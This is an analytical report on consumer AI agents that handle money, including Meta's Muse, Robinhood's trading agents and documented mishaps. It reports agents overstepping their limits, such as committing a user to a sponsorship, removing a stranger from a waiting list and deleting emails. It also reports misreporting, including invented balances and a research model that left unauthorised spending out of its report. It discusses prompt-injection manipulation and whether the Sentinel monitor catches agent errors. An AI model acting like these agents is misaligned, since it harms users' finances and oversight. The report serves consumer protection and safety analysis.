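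One employee's agent added the balances of two bank accounts to a message about tides and fishing weather. He had never shared a bank account with Muse and feared that he was seeing someone else's balances. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026), a member of the team behind Muse thought the agent was making such messages up because its instructions pushed it to write to users between sessions. If so, no data had leaked, but a user who trusted an invented balance might still overdraw an account.

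Meta called the cases isolated and said that it had already dealt with many of the invented messages and that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public. Many of the posts came from an employee group for reporting faults, so they are weak evidence of how often faults occur. They do show that staff who knew the product well could not always tell what it had access to.

### Uptake and first reviews

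Mint's reviewer, writing after a week with Muse, cited an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that the app had more than 3.4 million downloads. By mid-November the total had passed 10 million, according to Reuters. Meta had promoted Muse heavily to the 3.6 billion people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and it says about a quarter of those who set up an account return each day. These figures don't include how many users connected a card or an inbox, so the number of people who use Muse as a financial agent could be far smaller.

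Reviewers agreed that Muse was easy to start using. Radochia (2026) wrote in *I tried Meta Muse for a week* that it puts the user at ease right away, and Mint's reviewer called it the first such app she had tried that was made for "normal people". Engadget's reviewer needed only a phone number to log in on the web. Easy set-up brings in people who would never have installed an agent before, including some who stand to gain the most from help with bills. It also lets them start without opening the permissions page, which Engadget's reviewer recommended visiting first.

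The reviewers described where Muse stopped to ask for something, but did not count how often it did. In TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse AI agent*, the reviewer asked for a pair of shorts, picked one that Muse had found, and had to supply an Amazon login before Muse could buy it. Later, Muse drafted an email to his power company and waited for him to approve it. Mint's reviewer was buying a rain poncho when Muse prompted her to connect Link. She declined, took control of the browser and typed in her card number. She gave up the one-time card by doing this, but saw the checkout page herself.

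The Amazon order is the riskier arrangement, because a card stored with the shop can bypass Link just as it can bypass ChatGPT Wallet. Such orders may no longer be possible. Gadget Flow's *First impressions*, a blog post by a writer who had not been able to try Muse, says Amazon blocked Muse from its store less than two weeks after the launch.

### What outsiders can check about Sentinel

A user can read the audit trail, inspect the permissions and see each approval request, but these don't show how well Sentinel decides. After a week without a request, the user cannot tell whether Muse attempted nothing risky or Sentinel let something risky through.

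OpenAI reported how often its early agents failed to ask before an action that needed approval. Meta's launch announcement gives no comparable rate for Sentinel and does not explain how Sentinel distinguishes low-risk actions from sensitive ones. The test by Reuters, Signal and AI Now comes closest to an independent trial, but it covered access to messages on three kinds of device, not purchases. It also may not have tested Sentinel much, because Sentinel checks outgoing traffic and the test involved text coming in from the user's own phone.

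Outsiders would also need to know whether Muse and Sentinel tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose Muse attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000 and Sentinel misses a tenth of those attempts. If these failures are unrelated, one task in 10,000 ends in harm. If the hidden text that fools Muse usually fools Sentinel as well, the rate stays close to one in 1,000, and Sentinel adds very little. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, which suggests it runs on an AI model, but the announcement does not identify the model.

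Meta has promised a later version, Muse Confidential VM, in which only the user would hold the key to the data on the virtual machine. This would make Meta's privacy claims easier to test. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that, until then, Meta's promise to keep conversations away from its advertising systems is a policy that the system itself does not enforce. Encryption would keep Meta from reading a user's bills, but it would not make Sentinel any better at spotting a bad purchase.

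Meta's security guidance for developers, the Agents Rule of Two, advises that, until research finds a reliable defence against prompt injection, an agent should combine no more than two of three abilities in a session: reading untrusted material, reaching private data, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. Muse has all three when it reads a stranger's web page while it has access to the user's inbox and can fill in a form. The user supervises purchases and emails. Sentinel is the check on everything Muse may do without asking, but Meta has not yet published a figure that would let the public judge whether it is reliable.

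## Robinhood: trades and card purchases without a final approval

Robinhood, a US brokerage, lets customers skip final approval, whereas Meta promises that Muse users will approve every purchase, whichever setting they choose. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect an outside AI agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, that can trade shares and pay by credit card without their final approval. In September it announced an agent in its own app that asks customers to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears any loss either way.

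### What the agent can reach

Robinhood (2026) launched Agentic Trading and the Agentic Credit Card together. Agents connect to both through the Model Context Protocol, the open standard that Schwab also chose, so they don't need the customer's password.

To let an agent trade, the customer opens and funds a separate account, which is the only one where the agent can place orders. At first it could trade only shares, but by November Robinhood had added options and crypto, according to Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the firms it features. The agent can also read the account numbers, balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. If a customer puts $500 in the separate account to protect their savings, the agent can't spend savings held in their other Robinhood accounts, but it can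 still see them.

For shopping, Robinhood issues a virtual card with a different number from the customer's main card. According to Robinhood's help page *Agentic Credit Card*, the agent must find the goods and reach the checkout by itself, then get the card number from Robinhood. The agent can see this card's purchases and settings but nothing else in the customer's accounts. The number works for more than one purchase, unlike the single-use cards that Link can issue for Muse. If a hostile web page tricked the agent into revealing the number, a thief might be able to use the card until it reached its limit or the customer deleted it.

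### Which setting is the default

| Product | Starting position | How the customer removes approvals | What still limits the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card, outside agent | The customer chooses during set-up; Robinhood describes approval as something to opt in to | Declines approvals at set-up or switches them off later in the banking app | A compulsory monthly limit |
| Trading, outside agent | Depends on what the customer has told the agent | Tells the agent to act without asking | The money in the separate account |
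| Trading, Robinhood's in-app agent | Approvals on | Turns the setting off, at any time | The money in the separate account and any trading limit the customer sets |

Robinhood requires customers to set a monthly limit on the card unless they approve each purchase, although Fortune (2026) described the limit as optional. Customers can also ask for an alert when the agent spends more than an amount they choose.

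Outside agents that trade had the weakest default. In May Robinhood promised that agents would show customers an order in advance "when appropriate". Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* describes one tool that simulates an order and collects warnings, and another that places it, but states no requirement to run the simulation first. So unless the AI company had added its own check, the customer saw the order in advance only if the model followed its instructions. OpenAI's Operator had the same weakness. Robinhood has since begun to add an approval setting for outside agents, but Finder reported in November that some customers still did not have it.

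The in-app agent, Robinhood Agents, has a better default. Approvals are already switched on when users see the setting during set-up (Robinhood, 2026). The default matters because the app is meant for people with no experience of AI, while the May version required users to add a connection address to an AI program on a desktop computer.

### The warnings and who bears the loss

Robinhood warns that customers could lose their entire investment and that an agent's strategy may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It also says on its trading pages that an agent told to act without approval can place trades without confirmation. On the card page, it tells customers that switching approvals off and relying on the monthly limit is their own decision.

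These warnings appear on help and product pages, which a customer may never open. The pages don't show what the app tells someone when they turn approvals off. In early November, Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* listed no agreement whose title mentioned agents. It did list a separate acknowledgement for Auto-send, a feature that lets people skip most confirmation messages when they place their own orders. The terms for agents may be in the general customer agreement, which Robinhood revised on 30 September, the day after it announced the in-app agent.

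Robinhood says customers "assume all risk" for the agent's orders and are solely responsible for its card purchases. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) confirms that customers bear this risk even for trades they never approved. Robinhood offers to compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did and to help resolve disputes, but it does not promise to refund the difference.

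Investor insurance does not cover a bad or unintended trade at a solvent brokerage either, as Finder's *What happens to your money* explains. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 of a customer's assets if a brokerage fails and the assets go missing. Finder compared the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five leave the investment risk with the customer.

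Robinhood's position is harder to defend for its in-app agent, because the company chooses which AI models to offer and supplies the tools and the screen. Its product page nevertheless repeats that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents. A customer who sets up an agent in a brokerage's app could easily assume that the brokerage is monitoring it. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports the company's view that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that a customer who relies on one is in much the same position as someone who asks the internet or a friend. A friend cannot normally place the order, though the comparison may fit a suggestion about which share to buy. Roberts considers the legal position unclear.

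Robinhood's terms do not settle what a credit cardholder can recover under payment law. American Banker asked Visa and Coastal Community Bank, which issues the card, how they would treat disputes over purchases the agent had misunderstood, but neither had answered when *Robinhood's bet on agentic trading and purchasing is 'wake-up call'* was published.

### Caps, approvals and stop controls

Customers can limit the damage from an agent in several ways, but each is easy to overestimate. A cap limits the size of a loss, an approval request lowers the chance that a mistake goes through, and a stop control reduces how long mistakes continue.

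The balance of the separate account is a reliable cap only if the account cannot borrow. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, allowed for accounts that trade with borrowed money and warned that testers could lose more than they had put in. These terms do not cover customers, but customers still have good reason to check whether the account they are opening can borrow. According to Roberts, users of the in-app agent can also limit how much it trades at a time. That limit reliably caps spending only if Robinhood enforces it outside the model.

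A customer can stop an agent by disconnecting it or deleting its virtual card. Under the employee test terms, however, pausing the agent did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received.

An invented example shows how these controls work together. A customer puts $1,000 into an agent's account, limits each order to $100 and turns approvals off. At bedtime they tell the agent to buy $100 of a company's shares if the price falls 2%, meaning it to buy only once. Every hour from 11 pm, the agent checks the price, finds it still 2% down and buys $100 of shares. The customer wakes at 6.30 am to eight notifications and disconnects the agent, which has spent $800.

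The amount spent is the order size multiplied by the number of orders placed before the customer stops the agent, up to the balance of the account. Changing one detail at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the invented example | Amount spent |
|---|---|
| None | $800 |
| The customer deposits only $300 | $300 |
| The customer is awake and disconnects the agent after the midnight purchase | $200 |
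| The customer sleeps until 9 am | $1,000 |
| The agent checks every minute instead of every hour | $1,000 by 11.09 pm |
| Approvals are on and the customer is asleep | Nothing |

The $100 limit never blocks an order, because each order is the right size and the mistake is that there are too many. A daily limit of $100 would have been far more useful. A stop control is of little use against an agent that acts every minute, which the employee test terms allowed for automated tasks. The customer would have had nine minutes to notice the problem.

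Requiring approval would have prevented the overnight purchases, including the one the customer wanted, because the customer was asleep. If they had been awake, the first request would have looked correct, and they would have been right to approve it. Anyone who read the second request, an hour later, would have seen the mistake, but a customer used to approving the agent's orders might have approved it too.

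The customer still owns the $800 of shares, so their loss depends on the price when they sell. If it falls another 10% before they can sell, they lose $80, compared with $10 on the single purchase they intended. If the $800 had bought an option that expired worthless, they would lose the whole amount.

### Why a customer might turn approvals off

Some opportunities disappear while the agent waits for the customer's approval. Robinhood suggests telling an agent to book a table at a popular restaurant as soon as one becomes free, or to buy a pair of trainers when the price drops below $300. A customer who sees the approval request after a meeting may find the table gone. A strategy that buys shares after a sudden fall and sells them when they recover can also miss its chance during the wait.

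The argument for skipping final approval is even stronger for standing strategies. An investor who wants to keep 20% of an account in one company and 80% in another has already made the decision, and the trades needed to restore that split are mostly arithmetic. Asking the investor to confirm them invites second thoughts, and falling prices might frighten the investor into abandoning a sensible plan. Investors already use limit orders, which go through without a second confirmation when a share reaches a chosen price.

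The money also belongs to the customer. An adult can put $1,000 into a single risky share without asking anyone's permission, so it would be odd to forbid them from letting an agent manage the same $1,000 in an account they opened for the purpose. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, presents the in-app agent as a way to give ordinary people tools that hedge funds and banks have kept to themselves. Robinhood also points out that with its connection, customers don't need the unofficial workarounds they need elsewhere. If the realistic alternative is to give an agent the password to everything, an agent that trades without approval in a small separate account is much safer.

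For small, regular purchases, the card already offers something that ChatGPT Wallet lacked at launch, a spending limit that can replace individual approvals.

### Trades nobody can undo and customers who do not watch

The argument is weaker for trades than for shopping. A customer can often return the wrong trainers, but to get out of a mistaken trade, they have to make another one at the current price, and they may owe tax on the result.

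Most of Robinhood's examples also don't depend on speed. A long-term investor who rebalances a portfolio would usually lose little by waiting until it was convenient to approve the trades. Speed is a reason to waive approval for particular orders that the customer has described in advance. But Robinhood describes its in-app setting as approval for "each trade", which suggests that a customer who wants one fast strategy has to give up approval for everything else the agent does in that account.

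The comparison with limit orders also assumes that the agent will carry out the rule as the customer understood it. A limit order contains a price and a quantity, while an agent has to interpret a sentence. Bug.hr's *Robinhood otvorio API za AI agente* describes a 2025 trial by Nof1, a start-up working on AI for finance, which gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade crypto. They made a profit in only 6 of 32 results and reacted strongly to seemingly trivial changes to their instructions. The models are now out of date. Their sensitivity to wording is more relevant to approvals than their losses, because a customer who approves nothing finds out how the agent understood an instruction only after it has traded. The losses alone would not justify requiring approvals, since customers don't know which way crypto will move either.

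Robinhood expects customers to notice such problems. It makes them responsible for monitoring the account and notifies them after every trade. But it also advertises a forthcoming feature, Loops, that would let an agent follow a strategy "while you sleep". *Robinhood bringt KI-Agenten ins Depot* (Hammer, 2026) reports that Loops could keep trading with the app closed, even during extreme market swings. A sleeping customer cannot use the stop button, so the money in the account is the only dependable limit on the loss.

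Robinhood also has a financial interest in how often its customers trade. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, an investor-protection group, told reporters that trading more often increases Robinhood's revenue but does not benefit typical small investors. Analysts at KeyBanc also predicted that faster trading would help revenue grow. How much Robinhood would earn from each order an agent places is uncertain. Trading firms pay Robinhood for the chance to execute its customers' orders, and The Information notes that they might pay less for orders from agents that react quickly to news, or more if the agents are easy to predict.

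The argument that people should be free to risk their own money is also weaker if many agents react in the same way. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned that autonomous systems responding to the same signals could amplify price swings in a crisis, and those swings would affect investors who had never used an agent. This effect has not been documented for Robinhood's agents.

### Uptake, incidents and regulators

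By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened agent trading accounts. Finder's November review put the figure at about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion in trades, or roughly $8,000 per account. Roberts writes that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's figure counts every use of its tools, including price checks. Neither Robinhood nor the reviewer reports what share of customers have turned approvals off, which would be much more useful for understanding how people use the product.

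Finder's November review does not describe any loss caused by a Robinhood agent, though a customer who lost $80 overnight would have little reason to tell a journalist. The clearest loss it has reported happened outside Robinhood and involved Lobstar Wilde, a crypto bot built by an OpenAI employee. In February, after running for less than three days, the bot tried to send a stranger a small tip but instead sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 by its own account.

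FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerages, identified AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 oversight report. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended or leak sensitive data. It advised brokerages to build in safeguards, track what agents do and decide where people need to oversee them. Robinhood keeps a record of agents' trades but says it does not supervise the agents. An important question for Robinhood is therefore whether FINRA expects a brokerage to supervise an agent that the customer brings.

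In June 2026, House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman put similar questions to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. They asked its chair, Paul Atkins, to explain by 31 July how the agency oversees agentic trading. In November, Finder still described the rules as unfinished.

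## How agents spend or commit money against the user's wishes

An agent can commit its user to a payment without access to a card or account, because a message accepting an offer may be enough. In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny start-up in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. He asked an AI agent to arrange it and went to bed. By the time he woke up, the agent had agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship, which was more than he could afford.

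The New York Times reported the case in March, and The Star's *AI agents* (2026) reprints the article. Overnight, the agent looked up people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated, reaching the deal after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland. According to the article, the deal went against Heyneman's original instructions. The article does not quote them, so he may have ruled out any payment, set a lower budget or written something less definite.

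It is also unclear whether the agent was supposed to ask first, because the article does not describe Heyneman's settings. The agent ran on Tasklet, an automation service from the start-up Shortwave. Heyneman was asleep, so he cannot have approved the final message. Shortwave's founder, Andrew Lee, suggests letting an agent draft any number of emails but requiring it to check with the user before sending one. The same rule for texts would have prevented the deal, but it would also have held back the first message until morning, so there would have been no negotiation overnight.

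When Heyneman told the organisers that he could not pay, they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He told Hoffman (2026), in *An entrepreneur's 13 hours in Davos jail*, that he had paid €1,800 for a roundtable, which he missed after police detained him over a suspicious-looking device he had left unattended in a hotel. The two sums may cover different things, and neither account reports that he paid the 24,000 francs. Since he wanted to attend anyway, it is hard to say how much the agent's mistake cost him.

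### Four possible causes

Going by the Times, this was overreach, because the agent did something Heyneman had not allowed. With slightly different facts, the same bill could have had three other causes:

| Cause | What would have happened in Davos | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | Heyneman asked for a speaking slot and did not mention money | Stating a budget |
| Overreach | He told the agent not to pay, and it agreed to pay anyway | Software that blocks any acceptance until he approves it |
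| Manipulation by a third party | Someone convinced the agent that he had already approved the fee | The same block, if he recognised the deception |
| Poor choice within authority | He allowed 30,000 francs, and the agent bought a sponsorship when a free slot was available | Seeing the alternatives before the agent accepted |

A card spending cap would not have stopped the agent in any of these versions, because the agent made a promise without paying anything.

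### Vague instructions and overreach

In August 2026 an Australian man asked his agent whether it was possible to move him to the top of a gym class waiting list. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent removed the customer in first place, which moved its user from fourth to third. The agent said it had been testing whether the booking software would let it cancel other people's reservations. He told it to undo the change, but it could not restore the other customer's place.

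This is the nearest documented example of a vague instruction, although no money changed hands. "Is it possible to move me up?" can be a question or a polite request, and the agent treated it as a request. But people wouldn't normally read either one as permission to remove a stranger from the list, so the agent also overreached. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that users set up themselves, so the man did not have the built-in approval rules of a product like Muse.

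A similar ambiguity may explain why an agent started deleting emails by the thousands after Summer Yue, a researcher in Meta's AI lab, asked it to organise her email. Deleting old messages is one way to organise an inbox, but few people would expect an agent to delete so many without asking first.

Clearer wording helps only if the user foresees the problem and the agent follows the instruction. Heyneman might have written "don't pay for a ticket" without thinking of sponsorships. If he did forbid all payments, the agent ignored a clear instruction. A Meta employee reported that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, which would also be overreach if the report is accurate.

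Some users accept this risk. Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley whose agent pays parking tickets and texts restaurants, told the Times that human employees make mistakes too. That attitude is reasonable for a $60 ticket, but a new employee asked to find a speaking slot would probably have phoned before committing a tiny company to $31,000.

### Manipulation and the current state of prompt injection

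The closest documented case of a loss through manipulation is that of Lobstar Wilde, a crypto bot that gave away all its holdings in February 2026 after a stranger on X jokingly asked it for a small sum to treat an uncle's tetanus. According to SMARTmania's *Šílená chyba umělé inteligence. Robot uvěřil vtipu a během sekundy rozdal miliony*, the intended transfer was 52,439 tokens, but a technical error caused the bot to send more than 52 million. The transfer was irreversible, and the recipient quickly sold most of the tokens for much less than their nominal value.

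The bot sent money because of the joke, but the technical error made it send everything. It was a developer's experiment, so no consumer lost savings. Still, the stranger got the money with a sad story and needed no technical skill.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that newer models are less vulnerable to the crude prompt injection attacks used early on. The most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving away money, information or access. These attacks mislead the model about the situation so that the harmful action looks like part of its task.

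This makes the attacks hard to filter out. Some companies put a second program between the agent and the outside world to detect malicious text, but OpenAI says such programs usually miss fully developed attacks. The filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. For example, a customer's message saying that a refund never arrived can be worded the same way whether or not it is true.

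OpenAI recommends limiting what agents can do so that a successful deception does limited damage. Companies do the same with employees who handle refunds. They give those employees rules, but also limit how much they can refund because they expect some customers to deceive them anyway. In ChatGPT, a safeguard called Safe Url detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either asks the user first or blocks the transmission. The equivalent for money would be a low spending cap or a payment system that releases nothing until the user approves.

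OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection "an evolving security challenge", predicts that attackers will keep developing new methods, and warns that its advice to users may not prevent every attack. Meta assumes in its guidance for developers that no reliable defence exists yet. It would be hard to show that the problem had been solved because, as with Operator's monitor, good test results cover only the attacks that the testers know about. A shopping agent also cannot ignore what strangers write, since it has to read shop pages and emails to do its work.

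Most attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows about fail because the model refuses to go along with them. But one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of the tests. OpenAI expects the most intelligent models to eventually resist social engineering better than a human would, but says that using such a model will not always be feasible or affordable.

Vague instructions also make it easier for hidden malicious text to mislead an agent, so OpenAI warns against telling one to go through the user's email and do whatever is necessary. If the agent may only look up the date of a dental appointment, a payment is outside its task, even if an email tells it to make one.

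### Poor choices in a mock shop

Researchers can measure poor choices more easily than the other causes, because they can build a shop and decide in advance which purchase is best. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, adapted from real Amazon listings for goods such as toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines. The agent saw a screenshot of the page and chose one product for "a typical person" with no particular requirements.

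In one test, agents chose from eight listings that were identical except that one was cheaper. An agent choosing at random would miss the cheaper one 87.5% of the time. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time when the difference was small. Larger discounts led to far fewer mistakes. Missing a 1% discount on a $20 lamp costs the buyer only 20 cents, but an agent should find this task easy.

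In a larger experiment, the researchers created 500 random versions of the page for each of eight product categories. They varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges, then estimated how much each feature affected the agent's choice. Their statistical model, a conditional logit, gives every product a score, *U*, which adds up the effects of its features. The probability that the agent chooses product *j* is

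P(*j*) = exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) / [exp(*U*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*U*<sub>8</sub>)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to a product's score. This multiplies the odds of choosing the product by about 2.9 (exp(1.06)), which would raise a 10% chance of selection to about 24%. The effect of price on the score was −1.623 times the logarithm of the price, so the badge could offset a price about 1.92 times as high (exp(1.06/1.623)). On these estimates, the agent would choose a lamp with the badge at $38 about as often as the same lamp without it at $20.

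| Effect on a product with a 10% chance of selection | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance with a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance with 0.1 added to the rating | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price increase that the "Overall Pick" badge could offset | 92% | 65% | 138% |

Trusting a shop's badge may be reasonable. The agents had no way to know that the researchers had assigned the badges at random, regardless of quality. Choosing a product because of its position is harder to defend. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched that model's preference from the bottom row to the top, so a user's agent may start buying different things even though neither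 the user nor the shop has changed anything.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by badges, but some of the position effect remained. The latest models in the study also followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand almost perfectly. A household that asks for "toothpaste under $4" is therefore better off than one that asks for "good toothpaste", but it may still get whichever suitable tube the shop puts at the top.

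Sellers could exploit these habits without lying. The researchers had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, with instructions not to invent features. In a quarter of the combinations of product category and shopping agent, a single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases. The largest gain was 23.6 percentage points, for a phone cover. The buyer might be happy with the cover, but the agent would have picked it partly because its description was written to appeal to agents.

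The study did not test human shoppers on the same pages, so it cannot show whether users would have chosen better themselves. People also favour products near the top of a page and products with badges.

### Poor choices when agents deal with each other

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied a market where both customers and businesses used agents. The team, mostly from Microsoft, created fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. If a customer wanted empanadas and free parking, for example, their agent had to search for restaurants, ask about the menu and parking, compare offers and pay.

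The researchers scored each purchase as

benefit to the customer = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. The value was twice the average price of the items requested. If a meal normally cost $20, a suitable one at $18 gave the customer a benefit of $22 ($40 minus the $18 price). If the customer had asked for parking, the same meal at a restaurant without it gave a loss of $18, because they had paid for something they could not use. Most people would be less strict about a parking space, but this scoring penalises an agent for ignoring what the customer asked for.

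When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, the commercial models still did better than a rule of buying the cheapest matching meal without checking for amenities. So an agent could find a good deal, especially if something else had already narrowed the options.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not choose better.

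All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues report that replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality. They suggest that this tendency helps explain why longer lists led to worse results, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get its first offer from one of them. A user who wants an agent to haggle over an internet bill would want it to wait for a second offer.

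The researchers manually reviewed seven trials of Qwen3-14b, a small open model, and found that it sometimes bought far too much with no clear basis for its choices and sometimes stopped before paying.

Companies have since released much stronger models than those in either experiment, so the percentages are poor estimates of how today's agents would perform. Allouah and colleagues found fewer basic mistakes with newer models, but the preference for certain positions persisted even in the best models they tested. A developer that wants to show its 2026 agent no longer behaves this way could repeat both experiments, since the researchers published their code.

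### Why the agent's own report is not enough

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model, not a consumer product, had spent test tokens without permission in June and left this out of its final report. According to The Block, OpenAI discovered the omission only in September.

This case shows that a clean summary is not proof that nothing went wrong, though a single case with a research model does not show how often consumer agents leave things out. The gym agent reported what it had done, so its user could at least try to reverse it. Some Meta employees had the opposite problem, with Muse reporting transactions that never took place.

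Users can check the agent's summary of a payment against a bank statement, a card alert or the shop's confirmation, none of which the agent writes. Commitments are harder to check. The morning after the Davos deal, Heyneman's bank statement would have looked normal, and the evidence was in the messages the agent had sent. Someone who lets an agent negotiate therefore needs access to the actual messages, preferably in a record the agent cannot edit.

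### How many consumers have lost money

Very few consumer losses are on record, and none of these cases provides a confirmed sum that an ordinary consumer lost because of an agent's mistake. Heyneman paid a fraction of what his agent had promised, and it was for an event he wanted to attend. The gym customer lost no money, and Lobstar Wilde belonged to a developer. Meta employees said that prices invented by Muse had cost them money, but the press reports give no amounts.

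The true number is probably higher than the reported one. Six banks have warned that people who are curious about agents fear losing money to scams and do not know whom to contact if it happens, according to Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news service. People who do not know where to complain may never be counted. If they do call the bank, it may record an ordinary card dispute or a payment the customer made themselves, especially if the agent used the customer's login. Many poor choices would also go unreported because the buyer never notices them, such as when an agent buys a lamp for $38 after passing over the same one for $20.

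The number could also be low because losses are still rare. Many users have never connected a card, and the main shopping products ask for the user's confirmation before paying. Journalists are keen to report disasters involving AI agents, so a large loss would have a good chance of becoming public. The six banks want disclosure to be mandatory when an agent is involved in a transaction, which would also make it possible to count smaller losses.

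## What users think their agent can do

A user who finds an unexpected payment can tell whether the agent exceeded its permissions only if they know what they had allowed. People tend to judge what an agent can do by what they have seen it do. They notice the finished email or the spending summary but overlook the stored password or the permission they gave last month.

Most of the evidence comes from three studies published in 2026. One observed students using an agent, another asked software practitioners about the agents they work with, and the third analysed what people had asked ChatGPT and Gemini to do about money. None tested an agent connected to someone's real bank account.

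### The email that students wanted to see first

For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech as they used OpenClaw, the open-source agent behind the gym booking incident. All 20 had used ChatGPT. Twelve had tried a tool that acts on a user's behalf, usually only a few times, but none had used OpenClaw or anything with similarly broad powers.

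Each student gave the agent the same five tasks in the same order. The researchers supplied invented documents and a test email account, so a mistake could not reach a real professor. After each task, the students rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5 and wrote about the most confusing or risky part. Three of the scales produced these averages:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
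|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a final assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft. All 20 students commented on this, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. They wanted to be asked for approval much more on this task than on any other, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 20 people.

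The researchers call this reaction delegation regret. The user understands what the agent did and thinks it did the job well enough, but regrets that it went ahead without asking. A more capable model might write a better email, but the student still wouldn't have seen it before it was sent.

The students' comments suggest that they objected mainly to the unapproved action, not to the quality of the email. But the email task also got the lowest success rating, so some students may have been unhappy with the result too. None of the seven scales measured regret directly. The researchers also asked students to name the most confusing or risky part of every task, so even satisfied students had a reason to name something.

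The agent also may not have overreached, since the task was to write the email and send it. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it, but thought it should have waited for a person to review the draft, in case they wanted to add or remove something. The students seem to have assumed, without saying so, that the agent would send the email only after they had read it. An agent can therefore follow an instruction word for word and still go beyond what its user thinks they allowed. The couple who ask a dot for a better price on their internet make the same assumption when they expect to see the offer before the dot accepts it.

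In the schedule task, OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file, and eight students were surprised to find it in their folder. The file did no harm, but one student complained that the agent had not mentioned creating it.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want an agent to ask for approval when an action is both hard to undo and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They cite the final assignment task, which had the most at stake, but where students felt little need for approval requests. In that task, though, the agent only identified the file, and a student would still have had to submit it. The researchers acknowledge that the email and assignment tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. None of the tasks moved money, but a bank transfer, like the email, reaches someone else and is hard to undo.

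The students all came from one university and used one version of one agent. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to want confirmation at least as strongly as the students did, but people who don't know that an agent can act may not. Before they started, 15 of the 20 students listed security and unintended actions among their concerns. A person who thinks of the agent as a chatbot would have less reason to worry about either.

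People may also be more likely to mention approval if they have just watched an agent act without it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas, including communication, travel and personal finance. Communication was among the areas where they were most willing to let AI do the work.

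Those who were open to some automation also described how they wanted AI to do the task. In 48% of the answers, they asked it to carry out the task or act for them. In about two-thirds, including some of the same answers, they asked for help or for AI to work alongside them. They explicitly kept the right to review, approve or decide in only 8.8% of the answers, but many may have taken that right for granted, so a user who does not mention approval may still expect the agent to ask for it.

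### What software practitioners can see

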